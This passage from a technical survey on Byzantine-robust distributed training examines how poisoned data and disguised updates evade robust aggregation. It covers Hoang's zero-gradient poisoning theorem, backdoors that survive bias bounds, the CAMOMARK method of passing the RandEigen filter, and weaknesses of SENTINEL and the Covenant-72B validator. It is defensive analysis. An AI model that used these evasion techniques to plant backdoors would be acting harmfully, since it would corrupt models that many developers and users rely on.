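Hoang also shows how dimension can help an attacker who only supplies data. The attacker picks a target model and gives the poisoned examples exactly the labels that the target would predict, so their gradients are all zero at the target. If the server takes the geometric median of the per-example gradients, these zeros keep the median at zero as long as the unit vectors along the honest gradients have a sum of length at most the number of poisoned examples.

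In high dimension this is easy to satisfy, because honest gradients are nearly at right angles to one another and to their own average. The average of their unit vectors has length at most 12/√d. H honest examples therefore pull with a strength of about 12H/√d, and P poisoned ones can resist them if, with a small safety margin,

d ≥ 169·H²/P².

With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, this means about 1.7 million parameters. With one for every 1,000, it's 169 million, and with one for every 10,000, about 17 billion. The poisoned examples can have features from the same distribution as those of the honest examples, so only the labels distinguish them.

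The theorem supports the pessimistic view, but its conditions are demanding. It covers linear and logistic regression with features that vary equally in every direction. If the features varied mainly in 70 directions, 70 would probably replace d, and the attacker would need to supply a large share of the data. The published theorem also requires at least 6,272·d·ln d honest examples, or about 150 billion for 1.7 million parameters, although a variant covers smaller datasets. It proves that training would get stuck if it reached the target, but it doesn't prove that training would reach it. In practice, workers that average large batches would also send gradients that are much less scattered than those of single examples.

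Hoang recommends reducing the number of dimensions in the model. Hoang's experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST found a trade-off, in which larger models can represent more complex functions but also give the attacker more directions to use.

#### When the plain average does better

An attacker who can change only labels has much less power, because they cannot choose the direction of the features. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, the gradient of an example is its feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Changing the label therefore changes the gradient by at most √2 times the length of the feature vector.

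This limit explains the earlier finding that a plain average can beat robust rules under label poisoning. Suppose every poisoned gradient lies within a distance A of the honest average, and every honest one within ξ. The plain average then moves by at most εA. The trimmed mean's error has a bound of order

ε/(1 − 2ε) · ξ.

When workers hold very different data, A and ξ are about the same size. With 20% of workers poisoned, the average moves by at most 0.2ξ, while the bound for the trimmed mean is of order 0.33ξ.

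*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to training without a server, where each machine combines its model with its neighbours' models. The error of a robust rule then depends on the share of poisoned machines in each neighbourhood, which can be much higher than the share in the whole network. A suitably weighted average passes information through all the machines, so its error depends only on the overall share.

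In Peng and colleagues' MNIST example, each of ten machines held images of a single digit, and one machine changed every label b to 9 − b. The weighted average did well in both networks they tried. Five robust rules did much worse when the machines were connected in a fan shape. This example strongly favours the average, because only one machine held each digit and a robust rule could easily mistake that machine for an outlier. Peng and colleagues also say that the result does not cover attackers who send arbitrary models.

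### Why a small bias does not rule out a backdoor

The theorems on bias and convergence concern the loss on honest data. A backdoor affects inputs that honest data do not contain, such as images with a particular mark, so a model can satisfy every guarantee and still respond to the mark as the attacker wants. For example, the backdoors of Baruch and colleagues left accuracy on MNIST almost unchanged.

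A small shift can plant such a response because a fixed shift accumulates much faster than the noise in honest gradients. In the running example, a shift of 0.001 per round, a hundredth of the true gradient's length, adds up to 1 after 1,000 rounds, before multiplying by the learning rate. If moving in that direction hardly changes the loss on ordinary data, honest gradients will not push the model back.

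Limiting the bias still stops many existing attacks, because they were not designed to be this well hidden. Lee and colleagues plotted the gradients from three attacks on image models and one on a language model, and the poisoned gradients were outliers, much larger than the clean ones.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, show how to hide updates better, although for a benign purpose. As in their 2025 paper, some clients train on watermarked text, and the server uses RandEigen to filter out those clients' updates. The clients are in the same technical position as an attacker who wants to plant a lasting signal.

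The ordinary watermarks did not survive RandEigen. In one test with a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, plain averaging left a watermark signal with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹, meaning that chance would almost never produce it. Block-wise filtering weakened the signal to a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, and RandEigen left no evidence of it, with a p-value of 0.39.

Their method, CAMOMARK, disguises the updates. Each watermarking client also trains a private copy of the model on clean text to learn what an honest gradient looks like. It keeps the watermarked words fixed but adjusts the numerical vectors that represent them inside the model, the embeddings, to minimise

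‖g_watermark − g_clean‖² + λ·(1 − cosine similarity to the original embeddings).

The first term makes the update resemble an honest client's, and the second preserves the watermark. With two of 30 clients using CAMOMARK, each could detect its own watermark in the finished model with a p-value of 0.018. With four, the p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The watermark also remained detectable after most attempts to remove it by further training, deleting small parameters or training a new model on the old one's output.

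A watermark in word choice is much milder than a harmful backdoor, and 0.018 is fairly weak evidence. The experiment also doesn't show that an ideal filter would have failed. Huang and colleagues describe RandEigen as the only practical rule that achieves its theoretical guarantee, but they count the clients removed in each layer of the model separately, which suggests that RandEigen filtered layer by layer. If so, the layers' errors add up as they do for blocks. The experiment does show that updates can pass a modern filter round after round and leave a detectable trace.

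Percentages may also be a poor measure of this risk. Bareilles and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which poisoning a language model took nearly the same number of samples regardless of dataset size. If that holds generally, the share of the data an attacker needs shrinks as datasets grow, and a limit of 0.1% would offer little protection.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers still test most attacks and defences on small image classifiers. In September 2025, *Go With The Flow*, a paper on training language models over unreliable machines, described work on training language models with Byzantine nodes as "non-existent". That was close to the truth for training from scratch, but an exaggeration if it included fine-tuning, since Lee and colleagues had already tested RandEigen on BERT.

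Huang and colleagues have since tested robust aggregation on models with 410 million to one billion parameters, but they trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small low-rank additions. The server therefore aggregates vectors with only a few million coordinates, not many more than in the running example.

At larger scales, a model may be too large for one participant's machine, so the system splits its layers into stages on different machines, which pass activations forward and gradients back. This leaves fewer complete gradients to compare, and a false message corrupts the work of every machine after it. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines between the stages. These compare each message with a running average of earlier ones and exclude workers that deviate too far or too often.

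The experiments used language models of up to four billion parameters and up to 176 workers. Across more than 75 attack settings, the defence caught strong attacks more often than weak ones, and the attacks it missed raised validation loss only slightly. One attack used the size from *A Little Is Enough* but drew a new random value for every coordinate. Such errors largely cancel, like the random shifts discussed earlier, so this was a much weaker test than a fixed shift would have been. Validation loss also would not reveal a backdoor, and the defence needs an initial period with only honest workers.

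*Agora* (2026) describes another system that splits a model across the internet and lets anyone join. Its training loss stayed close to that of a centralised run even though machines dropped out. These dropouts are easier to handle than an attack because they do not all push the model in the same direction.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example of open participation, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Anyone with at least eight suitable graphics processors could take part. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in data centres.

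In each round, the system had a validator test some of the participants' updates instead of using any of the robust rules in this literature. The validator applied these updates to the model one at a time and measured whether the loss fell on a small sample of data. It also checked that an update helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data, which catches participants who copy someone else's work. It then rescaled the updates based on their median length and averaged those with the best scores.

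These checks would stop a participant who sent an enormous or reversed update, but they would be much less effective against one who did honest work and then added a sideways push to the update. In the running example, g + b, with b of length 1 and at right angles to g, has the same length as an honest gradient and lowers the loss about as much. The real updates were probably less noisy than those in the example, since each summarised 30 training steps and about 12 million tokens, so b would have to be shorter to match an honest update's length. Lidin and colleagues show that open participation at this scale can produce a good model, but nobody can tell from a benchmark score whether a participant planted something in the model.
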